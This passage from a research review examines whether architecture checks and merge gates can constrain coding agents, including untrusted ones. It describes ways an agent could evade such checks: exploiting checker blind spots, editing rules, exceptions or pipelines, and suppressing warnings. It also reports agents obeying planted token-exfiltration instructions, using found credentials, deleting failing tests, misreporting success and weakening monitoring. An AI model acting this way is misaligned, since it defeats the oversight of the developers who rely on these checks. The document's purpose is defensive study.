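Two recent projects turned the rules in context files into checks and then had people review a sample of the results. Ghimire and Damian used a language model to translate 184 written rules into a structured form, which an ordinary program compared with the import statements. The program found that 129 rules were never broken and 51 were already broken the day they were written.

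The reviewers examined 40 of the 129 intact rules and found that 5, or 12.5%, had a violation that the checker had missed. A checker can miss a dependency when the names in import statements don't match the folders, as happens in some languages, or when custom build settings hide an import. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%. If 12.5% held for all 129, about 16 rules would be broken in addition to the 33 that reviewers confirmed, and the checker would have found roughly two thirds of the broken rules. The code was open source, and its developers had no evident reason to hide anything from the checker.

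False alarms were more common. Reviewers did not confirm 18 of the 51 rules that the checker had flagged as violated. In 15 of these cases, the structured rule did not match the original sentence or left out an exception that the developers had stated. In two others, the checker had matched an import to the wrong target. Most of the false alarms therefore occurred because the checker correctly applied a mistranslated rule. The benchmark by Pruijt and colleagues could not reveal this kind of error because its rules were unambiguous. Among the intact rules, only 2 of 80 structured rules failed to express the original sentence fully. One would expect this difference if mistranslated rules tend to forbid things that the project does routinely.

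The same study tested individual changes, which is closer to what a merge gate does. The checker flagged 30 of 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes) as adding a violation, and reviewers confirmed 14. They found no missed violations in a sample of 100 unflagged commits, but this is weak evidence that the checker catches every violation. Confirmed violations occurred in only about 1 commit in 500, so even a checker that missed half of them would very probably have passed this test.

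*ContextCov* describes a system that generated 788 checks from the context files of 12 Python projects and ran them on the existing code. The checks produced 5,435 reports. Reviewers judged a random sample of 384 reports and found 82.81% correct, with a margin of error of almost five percentage points. If that rate holds for all the reports, more than 900 were false alarms. The figure isn't the precision of architecture checks alone, because it covers every kind of check, including rules about coding style. Only 158 of the 788 checks were architecture rules that a program can decide without a language model. The audit covered only reports, so it doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed.

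Some of ContextCov's false alarms are deliberate, because the system interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, an instruction to use one package manager (a tool that installs outside libraries) makes it block three others everywhere, even if whoever wrote it meant it for only one folder. The paper argues that developers can override a false alarm, but nobody notices a missed violation. This is a sensible choice for a security gate too, but the paper says the system is meant for well-intentioned agents that make mistakes and is not designed to stop a malicious actor.

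### Why an average is not a detection rate

All these percentages are averages over ordinary code, so a checker can catch a much smaller share of violations when an agent deliberately chooses ones the checker tends to miss.

A checker usually gives the same answer for the same construct. Suppose that dependencies of type *i* make up a share *p*ᵢ of those in ordinary code, and that *d*ᵢ is 1 if the checker reports that type and 0 if it does not. The average detection rate is the sum of *p*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all types. If an author knows what the checker covers and can choose the type, the detection rate is the lowest *d*ᵢ among the types that would serve the author's purpose. A checker that covers 33 of 34 equally common types has an average detection rate of 97%, but its rate against this author is zero if the remaining type would serve that purpose. Improving the checker from 26 types to 33 catches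 most of the careless violations it previously missed, but may not catch any more of the deliberate ones.

Zero is the worst case. An agent may not know the tools' gaps, or the one it knows may not help it do what it wants. An agent following hostile instructions from a web page may act crudely and trip an ordinary check. Some evidence also comes from malware written by a human attacker. Samhi and colleagues ran their 13 tools on Scylla, a family of Android malware that activates only under certain conditions, and only 4 could trace a path to the point that triggers the malicious code. A single family can't establish a rate, but the other 9 tools failed to reach code that a defender would want them to examine.

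Defenders could have the tools report where their analysis is incomplete. Rafieian and colleagues added warnings to the three Java tools at the places where each one gives up. On programs that their system had not learned from, the warnings covered 74% to 92% of the omissions. A merge gate could use these warnings to reject code the tool cannot analyze, and many of the rejected features seem replaceable. Guided by the warnings, a coding agent rewrote programs to remove 30 of 47 problem cases without changing what the programs did. The remaining 17 would need an exception or a person's attention. The warnings' coverage is an average over ordinary programs, so a code author who knew which omissions produce no warning could still exploit them.

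### False alarms at a merge gate

A stricter checker raises few false alarms when it enforces only a few simple rules. Ghimire and Damian's checker wrongly flagged 16 of 7,480 commits, or about 2 in 1,000. The same rate would produce about three false alarms over the 1,500 pull requests that Lopopolo's team merged in five months. But the projects in the study averaged fewer than two checkable rules each. A team that wrote fifty rules to confine every sensitive operation might see around a hundred false alarms over the same period, if they grew in proportion to the rules. Sabotage would presumably be much rarer, so nearly every alarm a reviewer investigated would be harmless.

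*Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* describes false positives as a major reason why practitioners do not adopt static security tools. A team that keeps the tool may respond to false positives by turning a blocking rule into a warning, as ContextCov does from the start for rules that need a language model's judgment, or by adding an exception. The exception usually stays in place after the change that prompted it. If it covers a whole folder, any later change in that folder can use the forbidden dependency without triggering the check.

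*ContextCov* treats a false alarm as a useful sign that a rule is badly written, and suggests that an agent that hits one could propose a correction to the context file. This should make the rules more accurate over time if the agent is well-meaning, but an untrusted agent could propose a change that removes a working rule. Reviewers will be more likely to believe such a proposal the more often they have seen the checker be wrong.

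## Experiments with coding agents under architectural rules

In 2026, researchers published several experiments on how coding agents behave when they have rules to follow and a checker that reports their mistakes. Benchmarks do not cover this, since they measure how well a checker finds violations in existing code. The agents were ordinary commercial or open models doing ordinary programming tasks, and only some of the rules concerned dependencies.

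### Turning instructions into checks

*ContextCov* comes closest to directly testing architecture checks on an agent at work. The system starts with a project's context file and keeps each instruction together with the headings above it, because developers often rely on headings to show what an instruction covers. If "Use pytest" (a Python testing tool) appears under "Backend" and "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a complete rule about testing backend code. The resulting check applies only to that part of the project.

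Next, a model sorts the rules by how a program could check them, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes the checks. Rules about commands become small programs that can block a command before it runs. Rules about the source code, such as a preferred coding style, become searches through the parsed code. For dependency rules and layering constraints, the system reads the import statements, builds a graph of the modules, and looks for forbidden connections, circular dependencies and misplaced files.

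Some architectural rules need judgment. For example, VS Code's instructions forbid one component from using another's storage keys (the names under which it saves data), and an import graph does not show such use. A language model reviews changes against such rules, but it can only issue warnings. Of the system's 788 checks, 296 concerned commands, 241 source code and 251 architecture. A model was needed for 93 of the architectural checks. Developers can read and edit all 788 checks before use.

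*CodeSpec* (2026) applies a similar idea to connections that must exist. It breaks a requested feature into a chain of code units, then generates checks that each unit exists, that neighboring units have the intended relation, and that the right data passes between them. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* cites a pass rate of 71.8% on complex tasks with these executable specifications, compared with 43.8% with written ones. Such a check could detect that a change had removed a required call to an authentication module, if someone other than the agent had specified the call.

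### The trial on 300 tasks

ContextCov's trial used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The problems date from before agents were common, so a language model wrote a context file for each project, using only rules from contributor guides and configuration files. The agent was OpenCode, an open-source tool, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, it had only the context file. In the second, a critic model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each patch (a proposed set of edits) with the file and returned comments. In the third, ContextCov's checks supplied the feedback. The second and third conditions each allowed up to five rounds of corrections.

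| | Instructions alone | Critic model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patches with no violation, by ContextCov's checks | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Average violations per patch, by ContextCov's checks | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Final patches with no violation, by the critic model | 29.2% | 50.3% | 30.1% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |

The violations that remained under ContextCov all concerned source-code rules, not commands or architecture. The paper gives no such breakdown for the other two conditions, so it is unclear how many architectural violations the checks prevented. There may have been few to prevent, because a typical SWE-bench task is a small repair inside existing modules.

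The 88.3% figure comes from ContextCov's own checks. The agent had already used those checks' reports to revise its work, stopping only when they reported no more violations or it ran out of rounds. The result shows that an agent can usually satisfy a check that reports precisely what is wrong, but not that it followed the rules as the developers meant them, since the checks raise false alarms and may also miss violations. Patches revised with ContextCov's feedback scored highest on its own checks. When the critic model scored the same patches, ContextCov's advantage over instructions alone almost disappeared, and the patches revised with the critic's feedback scored highest.

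The critic's 50.3% calls for particular caution. For that condition, the paper reports the same count of clean patches, 151 of 300, and the same average of 1.01 violations under both yardsticks. This would be a strange coincidence and may be a copying error. Other evidence on models as critics is more favorable. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) tested several models on decisions recorded in 109 open-source projects, and the best were more than 90% accurate overall. They did well on decisions that were explicit and visible in the code but struggled with those that were implicit or involved several modules.

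The counts of solved tasks are more independent, because SWE-bench's own tests determine them. The agent solved 172 tasks with ContextCov and 159 with instructions alone. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant (*p* = 0.031) but does not correct for making three such comparisons, and a standard correction would require a *p* below about 0.017. The safer conclusion is that the checks did not visibly reduce the number of tasks solved. Of the 265 patches that passed every check, 109 still failed to solve the task.

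### How often working code breaks a stated rule

Tests that the agent never sees would measure compliance more fairly. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects around requirements that reviewers had raised on real pull requests. Every task has one hidden set of tests for the repair and another for the requirement. In one task, the program must reject an unsupported type of data, and the requirement is that the error message name the type. Each task also comes with a sample patch that passes only the repair tests and one that passes both sets, which shows that the requirement can be met but that a successful repair does not guarantee it.

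Four models attempted every task with the requirement stated. They produced 644 patches that fixed the bug, and 221 of these, or 34%, broke the requirement. The share ranged from 29.5% for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, to 53.6% for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest. Stating the requirement raised the share of GPT-5.5's working patches that met it from 54.6% to 70.5%. Most of these requirements concern error handling and data types, so 34% is not a rate of architectural violations.

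Compliance is harder still when several rules apply at once. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of model and agent software on 358 tasks with instructions about which files to edit, which tools to use and in what order to work. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding tool called Cline, met 70.1% of the constraints but met every constraint on only 19.0% of the tasks. A team that relies on written rules to confine sensitive operations needs the agent to follow all of them. However, only 49 of the benchmark's 2,836 constraints concern dependencies and build settings, and many of the failures were in the order of work, the use of tools and the agents' reports.

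*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on projects in which users gave new instructions over an average of seven turns. Even the leading model failed about 20% of the constraints, and compliance dropped quickly as sessions grew longer. Compliance held up better for rules in a repository's policy file than for instructions the user gave along the way. This modestly supports keeping architectural rules in such a file.

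### What structural rules cost

Rules can also make it harder for an agent to produce working software. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) gave agents 80 tasks to build a web application's server side from scratch and 20 to add a feature. They kept the application's external interface the same throughout and varied the structural requirements, such as architectural patterns, a particular database, or a library that translates between database tables and the program's objects. Ghimire and Damian give the average drop in the share of tests passed as 27 percentage points when a task adds more structural constraints. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* gives 30.

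ContextCov's agent showed no such drop, and in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, adding constraints raised task completion by an average of only 0.7 points. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. An agent that builds an application from nothing has to create the required layers itself, whereas an agent that repairs an existing project can mostly leave them as they are. If so, strict rules would reduce task completion most in new systems, where they are also easiest to build into the design.

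*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* contains an example of a dependency rule obstructing honest work. Six models built a small task-management program whose services were not allowed to call one another and had to communicate by publishing events. When someone comments on a task, the program has to notify the person responsible for the task. The comment service does not store that person's name, and the rule prevents it from calling the task service to get it. In the best solutions, the router, which receives requests from outside, passed the name along. Some agents given the rules only in ordinary prose improvised other workarounds, and others silently broke the rule.

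An import check would catch a direct call between the services but could not determine whether a workaround respects the rule's purpose. The study scored compliance with both an import check and a model as judge, and the two scores were weakly correlated (*r* = 0.21). Each method found violations the other missed.

### A written rule and an enforced one

Developers also write security rules into context files. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code, which can block an action before the agent takes it. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. The rest work only if the model interprets them correctly and follows them.

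In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, published in November, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare a written rule with an enforced one. The study covered four agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. They worked on up to 20 small repositories with their permission prompts switched off. The three conditions were no rules file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules.

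All the agents except Gemini CLI, whose prepaid credit ran out, also faced four boundaries:

- The approved address of a service refuses a request, and an older address marked "do not use" would do the job.
- The agent's credential does not work, but a more powerful one and a destructive administrative command are within reach.
- Text that the agent reads during the task tells it to send its access token to another address.
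- A file in the repository recommends an invented outside package for a job that Python's standard library can do.

For these tests, Dhuri added a rule about the relevant boundary to the rules file. A gate in front of the simulated service blocked and logged forbidden requests. The first two conditions were meant to run both with and without the gate, but a script error caused them to run only with it. The neutral-file condition had no gate, and neither did any test of the package boundary. Each cell of the table covers 15 runs.

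| Boundary | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden address | Gate only: 1 tried, blocked | Gate and written rule: 0 tried | No gate: 1 got through |
| Destructive command | Gate only: 0 tried | Gate and written rule: 1 tried, blocked | No gate: 3 reached the service, which refused them |
| Planted instruction | Gate only: 2 tried, blocked | Gate and written rule: 1 tried, blocked | No gate: 3 got through, 2 with the token |
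| Invented package | No gate: 0 added it | Written rule only: 0 added it | No gate: 1 added it |

Agents tried to cross the boundary in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, and the gate blocked all 11 of their requests. In the 45 comparable runs without a gate, such requests reached the service 7 times. OpenCode with DeepSeek accounted for all 5 runs with blocked requests and 6 of the 7 cases in which requests got through. The study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

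The package boundary was the only one where no gate backed the written rule. No agent added the package in the 15 runs with the rule file, but none did in the 15 runs without it either. The experiment therefore shows that a gate stops the requests on its list, but leaves open how much a written rule restrains an agent. One result hints that the rule has some effect. In all five of its runs at the destructive boundary without a file, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found. With the file, it tried once, and the gate blocked the request. Dhuri regards five runs as too few to prove anything.

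This gate also differed from an architecture check in that it filtered the agent's requests as it worked, whereas an architecture check examines the code the agent has written. The package test is the closest of the four to a dependency rule. A rule that allowed only approved outside packages would have caught the one run that added the invented package, even if nobody knew the package's name beforehand.

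### Reports of success

One line in the rules file required that any operation a client might retry, such as a payment, carry a unique key so that repeating it does no harm. Codex CLI applied this rule to operations the tasks had not mentioned, and passed only 67.7% of the hidden tests, compared with 99.0% without the file. No other agent's score changed by as much as 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

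Dhuri does not treat these reports as lies. The agent's own tests had passed, and the file told it to choose the strictest reading of an unclear requirement. The 11 steps also come from only four repositories, where the first mistake carried over into later steps. OpenCode's final messages left out three of its nine uses of the token it had found.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalog of failures by coding agents, includes more serious cases. One agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorized configuration change when it had not. Another was explicitly told not to modify existing code, but changed core configuration files and stopped the system from starting. These failures can happen without bad intentions, but they are a good reason for a merge gate to run the checks itself instead of relying on the agent's report that they passed.

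### Rules that nobody states

Most architectural rules are not in any context file, so an agent can respect them only if it works them out from the code. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested whether agents can do this. A program generated three Python codebases, each with 27 to 30 modules and 15 or 16 planted constraints, such as a ban on one module importing another. The evidence for a constraint could be in a test, the documentation or the structure of the code. Each agent could take 20 actions, such as opening a file, and after every third action it had to list the dependencies and constraints it believed the codebase had.

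Sapunov scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the planted constraints that an agent found with the share of its answers that were right. A perfect score is 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.78, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.74, and Gemini 3 Flash, the weakest of the six models, 0.13. Some models also lost information they had found earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 12 correct dependencies from its description in a single update, which suggests one way that a non-malicious agent could break a rule it had already discovered.

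The best agents found some dependencies that a simple checker cannot. About 9% of the dependencies had no import statement and existed only because a settings file listed which modules to load. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex found all 19 of these. They did much worse on function calls between modules, reporting only about 15%. They also missed many plain imports, which a checker that reads every file would find easily, though the limit of 20 actions accounts for some of that.

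These results are preliminary because each model made only one attempt per codebase, and every model had scored zero on the constraints under an earlier wording of the prompt. Newer models are probably better at the task. That improvement would help a careless agent follow unwritten rules, but an untrusted agent could use the same ability to learn which connections the designers care about, so a team should not rely on keeping its rules secret.

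### From honest agents to untrusted ones

None of the agents in these experiments was trying to cause harm, and ContextCov is not designed to stop one that is. Its paper assumes that authorized maintainers write the context file, that the repository is not hostile, and that the checks run with read-only access. The first two assumptions are doubtful when an untrusted agent can edit the repository.

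The enforcement should carry over to untrusted agents, since a check that the agent cannot alter gives the same result for the same code whatever the agent intends. Similarly, Dhuri's gate blocked every request on its list. The compliance rates do not carry over, because ContextCov's feedback works because the agent uses each report to fix the problem, and an agent with other aims could use the same report to find code that passes without fixing it. Both agents would end with no reported architectural violations, as in the trial.

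An untrusted agent could violate the rules less often or more often than the honest agents did. If it wants to avoid attention, it may follow the visible rules more carefully than a careless agent does. It may violate them more often, particularly if the hostile instructions come from outside and the agent carries them out crudely. Dhuri's planted instructions are the closest these experiments come to that case. The agents pointed out the suspicious text in 27 of 45 runs, and a few obeyed it. In that experiment, however, the gate already had the forbidden address on its list.

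Innocent violations also make deliberate ones harder to recognize. Suppose that one change in 1,000 is sabotage and, optimistically, that sabotage always breaks a rule. If honest agents break a rule in 10% of their changes, only about 1 violation in 100 is sabotage. If feedback during the work reduces that rate to 0.1%, about half of the violations that reach the merge gate are sabotage. Tools built for careless agents could therefore help indirectly against untrusted ones, by making alarms at the gate rare enough to investigate properly. This benefit disappears if the saboteur also uses the feedback to remove its own violations.

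A direct experiment would need agents that pursue a harmful aim, and it would mainly measure the share of harmful changes that pass the architecture check. It would need a way to identify harmful changes independently of the check, or it would repeat ContextCov's measurement problem. The experiment would also have to measure how many of the same changes get through without the check, because an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to architecture.

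The agent's knowledge of the check also matters. In three of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode listed the programs running on its machine and could have learned that a gate was active, so researchers cannot assume that an agent is unaware of its surroundings. Experiments would need to report results separately for agents that know the rules and agents that do not. They would also need to record whether a blocked agent gives up or puts the harmful code in a module where the rules permit it, and whether human reviewers are then more likely to find it. Honest agents would have to work under the same rules, to show how many false alarms and failed tasks the rules cause.

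## Architectural rules in real repositories, and who can change them

Ghimire and Damian found that explicit dependency rules are scarce in ordinary repositories, and that the code already breaks nearly one in five of them when someone writes them down. Researchers running an experiment can instead choose rules that the code can satisfy. Ghimire and Damian searched the context files of 3,346 open-source projects by keyword and found 1,645 candidate sentences, of which 357 stated a dependency rule. A program could check about half of those, which left 184 rules from 115 projects, or about 3% of the sample. Other projects may keep their rules in the settings of a linter (a tool that checks source code for mistakes and style), which Ghimire and Damian did not search.

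### Rules that the code already breaks

Reviewers confirmed that 33 of the 184 rules were broken from the start. Nearly all of them were still broken when the study ended, although the study followed the typical project for only about two months. In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first context file. One Go project had a rule that agents must not import a standard JSON library in business code. That code contained 107 such imports when the rule was added and 107 when the study ended. Another project banned a user-interface library that its developers were "actively removing", and the number of imports fell from 132 to 74.

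Rules like these are goals, but most of the files don't label them as goals. Of the 33 rules that were broken from the start, 24 came from commits with no visible trace of an agent, so agents are not the main cause. Rules about outside libraries were broken from the start more often than rules about a project's own modules (14 of 58 versus 19 of 126). The numbers are small, but if the difference holds up, it matters for security, because limiting network or database access usually means restricting a library.

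New violations were much rarer. Only 14 of the 7,480 later commits added one that reviewers confirmed. The rate was 0.29% for commits with a visible trace of an agent (5 of 1,728) and 0.16% for the others (9 of 5,752). Comparing commits within the same project gives an odds ratio of 2.6, but the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a large one. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits. Some agents leave no trace, so their commits are counted among the others, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

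The agent-assisted violations resemble ordinary carelessness. In one, code in a layer that was supposed to be independent of a graphical toolkit imported that toolkit. In another, code used a library directly instead of through the project's wrapper. The study did not look for bad intentions, and neither rate predicts how often an untrusted agent would break a rule.

### Why a rule with many exceptions is a weak alarm

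If the team with 107 forbidden imports turned its rule into a strict merge gate, the gate would block every change until someone removed all 107, so the team would probably exempt the existing imports. Böckeler compares adding such controls to an old codebase with running a static analysis tool on it for the first time and "drowning in alerts".

The team can write the exemption in several ways. If it sets a maximum of 107 violations, a change that removes one and adds another passes. Ghimire and Damian's count also ignores an import that a commit merely moves, which is fair to developers reorganizing code. If the team exempts whole folders, new code in those folders can use the library without triggering an alarm. Listing the individual imports is the strictest option, but a file on the list can still start using the library for something new because it already has the import.

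Exemptions also increase the number of files that reviewers have to watch. In the online shop with 1,000 files, a rule about network access let reviewers concentrate on the 40 files in the service and network modules. If another 107 files have exemptions, reviewers have to watch 147, and the extra files may be scattered across modules that have no reason to access the network.

A new violation is also less suspicious when there are many old ones. An agent that adds the 108th forbidden import can point to 107 precedents, and well-meaning agents also copy existing patterns. The first violation of a rule that the code has always obeyed is much better evidence that something is wrong. Ghimire and Damian's checker found no violation of 129 of the 184 rules at any point. Those rules would make the best merge gates, although the checker missed violations of a few of them. For the broken rules, a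 gate that reports only new violations would still be useful outside the exempt code. At about one confirmed violation in 500 commits, a team could investigate each one.

### How seldom teams check and repair

Rules probably stay broken because nobody checks them. Melo, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptions of 395 Developers on Software Architecture's Documentation and Conformance*, first surveyed 58 professionals, most with experience as architects, and 31 of them did no conformance checking. The researchers interviewed 14 of the 58, then asked developers with more than 100 followers on GitHub whether they agreed with the study's conclusions, and 337 replied. More than 85% agreed that conformance tools are rarely used, and more than 70% agreed that people who check conformance usually do it without tools. Most also considered the tools complex and said that developers resist them.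 One respondent said that unless a violation causes a problem, everyone assumes the code follows the architecture.

Respondents to the follow-up survey said whether they agreed with general statements, which is weaker evidence than a count of what their own teams did. Only 7.7% of those invited replied. But *Software Architecture in Practice* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from interviews. The people interviewed knew that code diverges from its design but rarely used automated tools to check, partly because their documentation was out of date and nothing linked it to the code.

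Developers may leave violations in place even after a tool finds them. In *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, Buckley, Ali and colleagues (2015) studied five commercial systems at four financial services firms. An architect for each system built a reflexion model in a tool that marked violations on the diagram as soon as the architect assigned code to a part. The architects liked the tool, but in interviews at least four months later, none had removed more than half of the violations, two had removed none, and none planned to deal with the rest. They said that they lacked time, that new features took priority, and that the violations were deeply embedded.

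Only one of the five architects changed any code. He redirected a small set of calls through an existing interface because that violation particularly bothered him. Three architects, including him, changed or agreed to change the diagram. One had found code that bypassed the official interfaces, but his team told him that using the interfaces would ruin performance, so he redrew the design to allow the bypass. Some architects also corrected their assignment of code to parts, and in two cases this made a supposed violation disappear.

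These were reasonable decisions by people responsible for their systems. They show that changing a rule is often easier than changing the code, and that a plausible technical reason can be enough to justify the rule change. A coding agent can also offer such reasons, and it may not need to persuade anyone if it has permission to edit the rule.

The results are better when a check runs routinely. Ghimire and Damian cite *Introducing an Architectural Conformance Process in Continuous Integration*, in which Pinto, Terra and colleagues (2017) found that developers fixed the violations before each release. The architects in Buckley and colleagues' study were examining systems that had drifted for some time, and some violations would have taken a lot of work to remove. A gate that catches a violation on the day it appears avoids that problem.

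Most of this evidence also predates coding agents, which have made checks easier to write. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler notes that agents can write structural tests, set up custom linters, and draft rules from patterns they observe in the code. Rules drafted this way should have few violations at first. But they would also permit any unwanted patterns already in the code, so a person still has to decide which patterns the team wants.

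### OpenAI's agent-written codebase

In contrast to what these surveys describe, Lopopolo's team at OpenAI imposed strict layers on a new product and enforced them automatically when it had only three engineers. Lopopolo writes that companies usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. With coding agents, the team needed it early because the constraints allow "speed without decay or architectural drift".

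The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code that agents had produced. They replaced the weekly cleanup with written principles and background agents that regularly scan the repository for deviations and open pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and they then merge automatically. Another agent searches the documentation for statements that no longer match the code.

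Codex wrote the product, the layer checks, the pipeline configuration, the tests, the first AGENTS.md file, the release tools, the scripts that manage the repository, and many of the review comments. When an agent struggles, the engineers work out which tool or safeguard is missing and have Codex write it. People set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate the results, but they do not have to review individual pull requests.

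This arrangement suits the team's purpose. If Codex makes a mistake in a linter, the likely result is some untidy code that another agent can clean up later. But the arrangement protects poorly against an untrusted agent, because the same model writes the code, the rules that check it, the pipeline that runs those rules, and much of the review. A hidden aim or blind spot in that model could affect all four. Lopopolo doesn't mention any files that the agents are barred from editing.

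Lopopolo's account is evidence that a small team can maintain strict layers in a million lines of agent-written code for five months. He does not report how many violations the linters caught or whether anyone tested them with planted violations. He says that nobody yet knows how coherent the architecture will stay over several years, and warns against assuming that the results would carry over to other repositories without a similar investment in tools.

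### Who may change the check

A team that wants to use an architecture check against an untrusted agent has to decide who controls each part of it:

- **The rules** determine which dependencies are forbidden. In the online shop, deleting one line could allow the interface module to use the network.
- **The module map** determines which rules apply to a file. A file that moves from the interface module to the service module gains the service module's permissions, and a file outside the map may face no rules at all.
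- **The exceptions** may be in a separate list, in the linter's settings or in comments beside the code. Some of the apparent violations in Ghimire and Damian's study were exceptions that the developers had recorded only in a linter's configuration, so anyone reading the context file would not have known about them.
- **The build and pipeline settings** determine whether the check runs, which files it reads, and whether a failure blocks the merge.
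- **The checker** is itself a program, and a small change to it can stop it from reporting a whole class of dependency.

An edit to any of these can make a failing check pass while the forbidden dependency stays in the code. Most such edits are innocent, because designs change, maps contain mistakes, and checkers raise false alarms. A permanent ban on edits would soon leave the team with rules that no longer fit its code, so the safeguard depends on whether the agent can make such an edit without approval.

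At present, a coding agent can often change the architectural rules it is supposed to follow. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, a quarter of the context files were first added in a commit with a visible trace of an agent. In three projects, commits with such a trace added a rule and also contributed code that violated it.

Agents also edit the automated pipelines that build, test and release software. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by October 2025. Of these, 2,383 (about 7%) changed the pipeline's configuration. Maintainers merged them slightly less often than the rest (67.8% versus 71.8%), but for two of the agents, Copilot and Devin, they merged pipeline changes considerably more often than other changes.

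Ghaleb concludes that the agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code, because the pipeline ran successfully about 75% of the time in both cases. This is reassuring about broken builds, but it doesn't show whether the agents weakened any checks, since a pipeline that checks less is more likely to succeed. The study did not sort the edits by whether they made checking stricter or looser, though many were probably routine.

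Some agents run inside the pipeline. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) found pipelines that call a coding agent in more than 6,000 of about 196,000 GitHub repositories. These agents review pull requests, sort bug reports and modify code, and the pipelines declare varying restrictions on them. A merge gate should run where the agent cannot interfere with it, and a team that runs an agent in the same pipeline has to make sure it still does.

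### Suppressed warnings and altered checks

Exceptions are the easiest part of a check to change, and some agents create them by design. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that reviews warnings from SonarQube, a widely used static analysis tool. If the agent judges a warning correct, it repairs the code. Otherwise it suppresses the warning, either with a comment that silences all warnings on one line or with a label that silences one rule throughout a method or class. The developers told the agent to prefer the comment, because a label on a large class could also hide warnings about code added later.

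That is a sensible precaution, and a tool like this can save people much tedious work on false alarms. But the agent that judges the warning also suppresses it. If the agent is untrusted, or if hostile text in the code influences its judgment, it can suppress a real warning as easily as a false one. A suppression should therefore count as a change to the rules and need the same approval.

Agents also interfere with checks more directly. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) cites reports of coding agents that deleted or edited failing tests instead of fixing the problem. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

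Given these cases, it is unsafe to assume that an agent will leave an architecture check alone just because its task was something else. The cases don't establish how often agents would alter such checks, and no published study seems to have counted that. A team also can't rely on the agent to report what happened. *AgentLens* (2026) evaluates coding agents by reviewing records of their work. In 13 of 32 reviews, it found validation that was overstated or impossible to verify, including claims of success after a check had explicitly failed.

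### Protecting the rules

The simplest protection is to deny the agent write access to the rules. In an experiment on repairing rule violations, Wynter made the projects' rule files read-only, and the agents could still make repairs. A team can also keep the rules and the checker in a separate repository that the agent cannot reach. Either way, the gate should use the last approved version of the rules. If it used the version in the proposed change, the agent could rewrite the rules applied to its own code.

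If the rules have to stay in the same repository as the code, a team can require a specific person's approval to change them. GitHub, for example, lets a team name owners for certain files and block any change to those files until an owner approves it. The team also has to protect the list of owners and the setting that requires their approval. The protection fails if the agent works through an owner's account, because the system then records the agent's approval as the owner's.

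*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes treating agents' instruction files as software that needs its own supply-chain security. The system computes a cryptographic hash of each approved file, a short value that changes if the text does. It stores the hashes in a list authenticated with a secret key and refuses to install any file whose hash does not match. It also keeps a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that later changes can be detected.

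Madatha works for the company that built the system. Tests with planted violations confirmed that each mechanism works as designed, but they did not measure whether the system prevents harm in practice. The stamps are meant to detect accidental or automated corruption. They would help against an untrusted agent only if the agent could not obtain the key or approve its own version of a file. A matching hash shows only that the file is the approved version, which may itself contain a bad rule.

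Few public projects seem to manage their agent configuration files closely. Madatha examined 6,145 of these files from a survey of 10,008 GitHub repositories and found that 58% had only one commit. About 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, so a flawed or malicious instruction could spread widely. Fewer than 1% declared any limits on the agent's permissions, compared with 33% of pipeline files, though Madatha warns that the method for detecting these limits was fragile. Developers may also set permissions elsewhere.

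Agent configuration and pipeline files change rarely, so requiring human approval for each change would take little time. After adjusting for age, Madatha found about 0.4 commits a month to each agent configuration file and 0.6 to each pipeline file. If 7% of pull requests touched the pipeline, as in Ghaleb's sample, a person would have to read only about five a week, even in a repository as busy as Lopopolo's. That seems like little work for control over the check, and it is probably the best use of limited human attention in a repository where agents write nearly everything.

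The person approving a change still has to judge it well. The architects Buckley and colleagues describe relaxed rules for performance reasons that may have been good, but an owner who gets a similar argument from an agent may have little time to test it. Recording why each rule exists would help. An exception for speed can be acceptable when the rule keeps screens separate from business logic, but an exception to a rule that keeps card numbers away from the network deserves much more suspicion. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of agent instructions by Zarzycki (2026), which found that 74% gave no reason.

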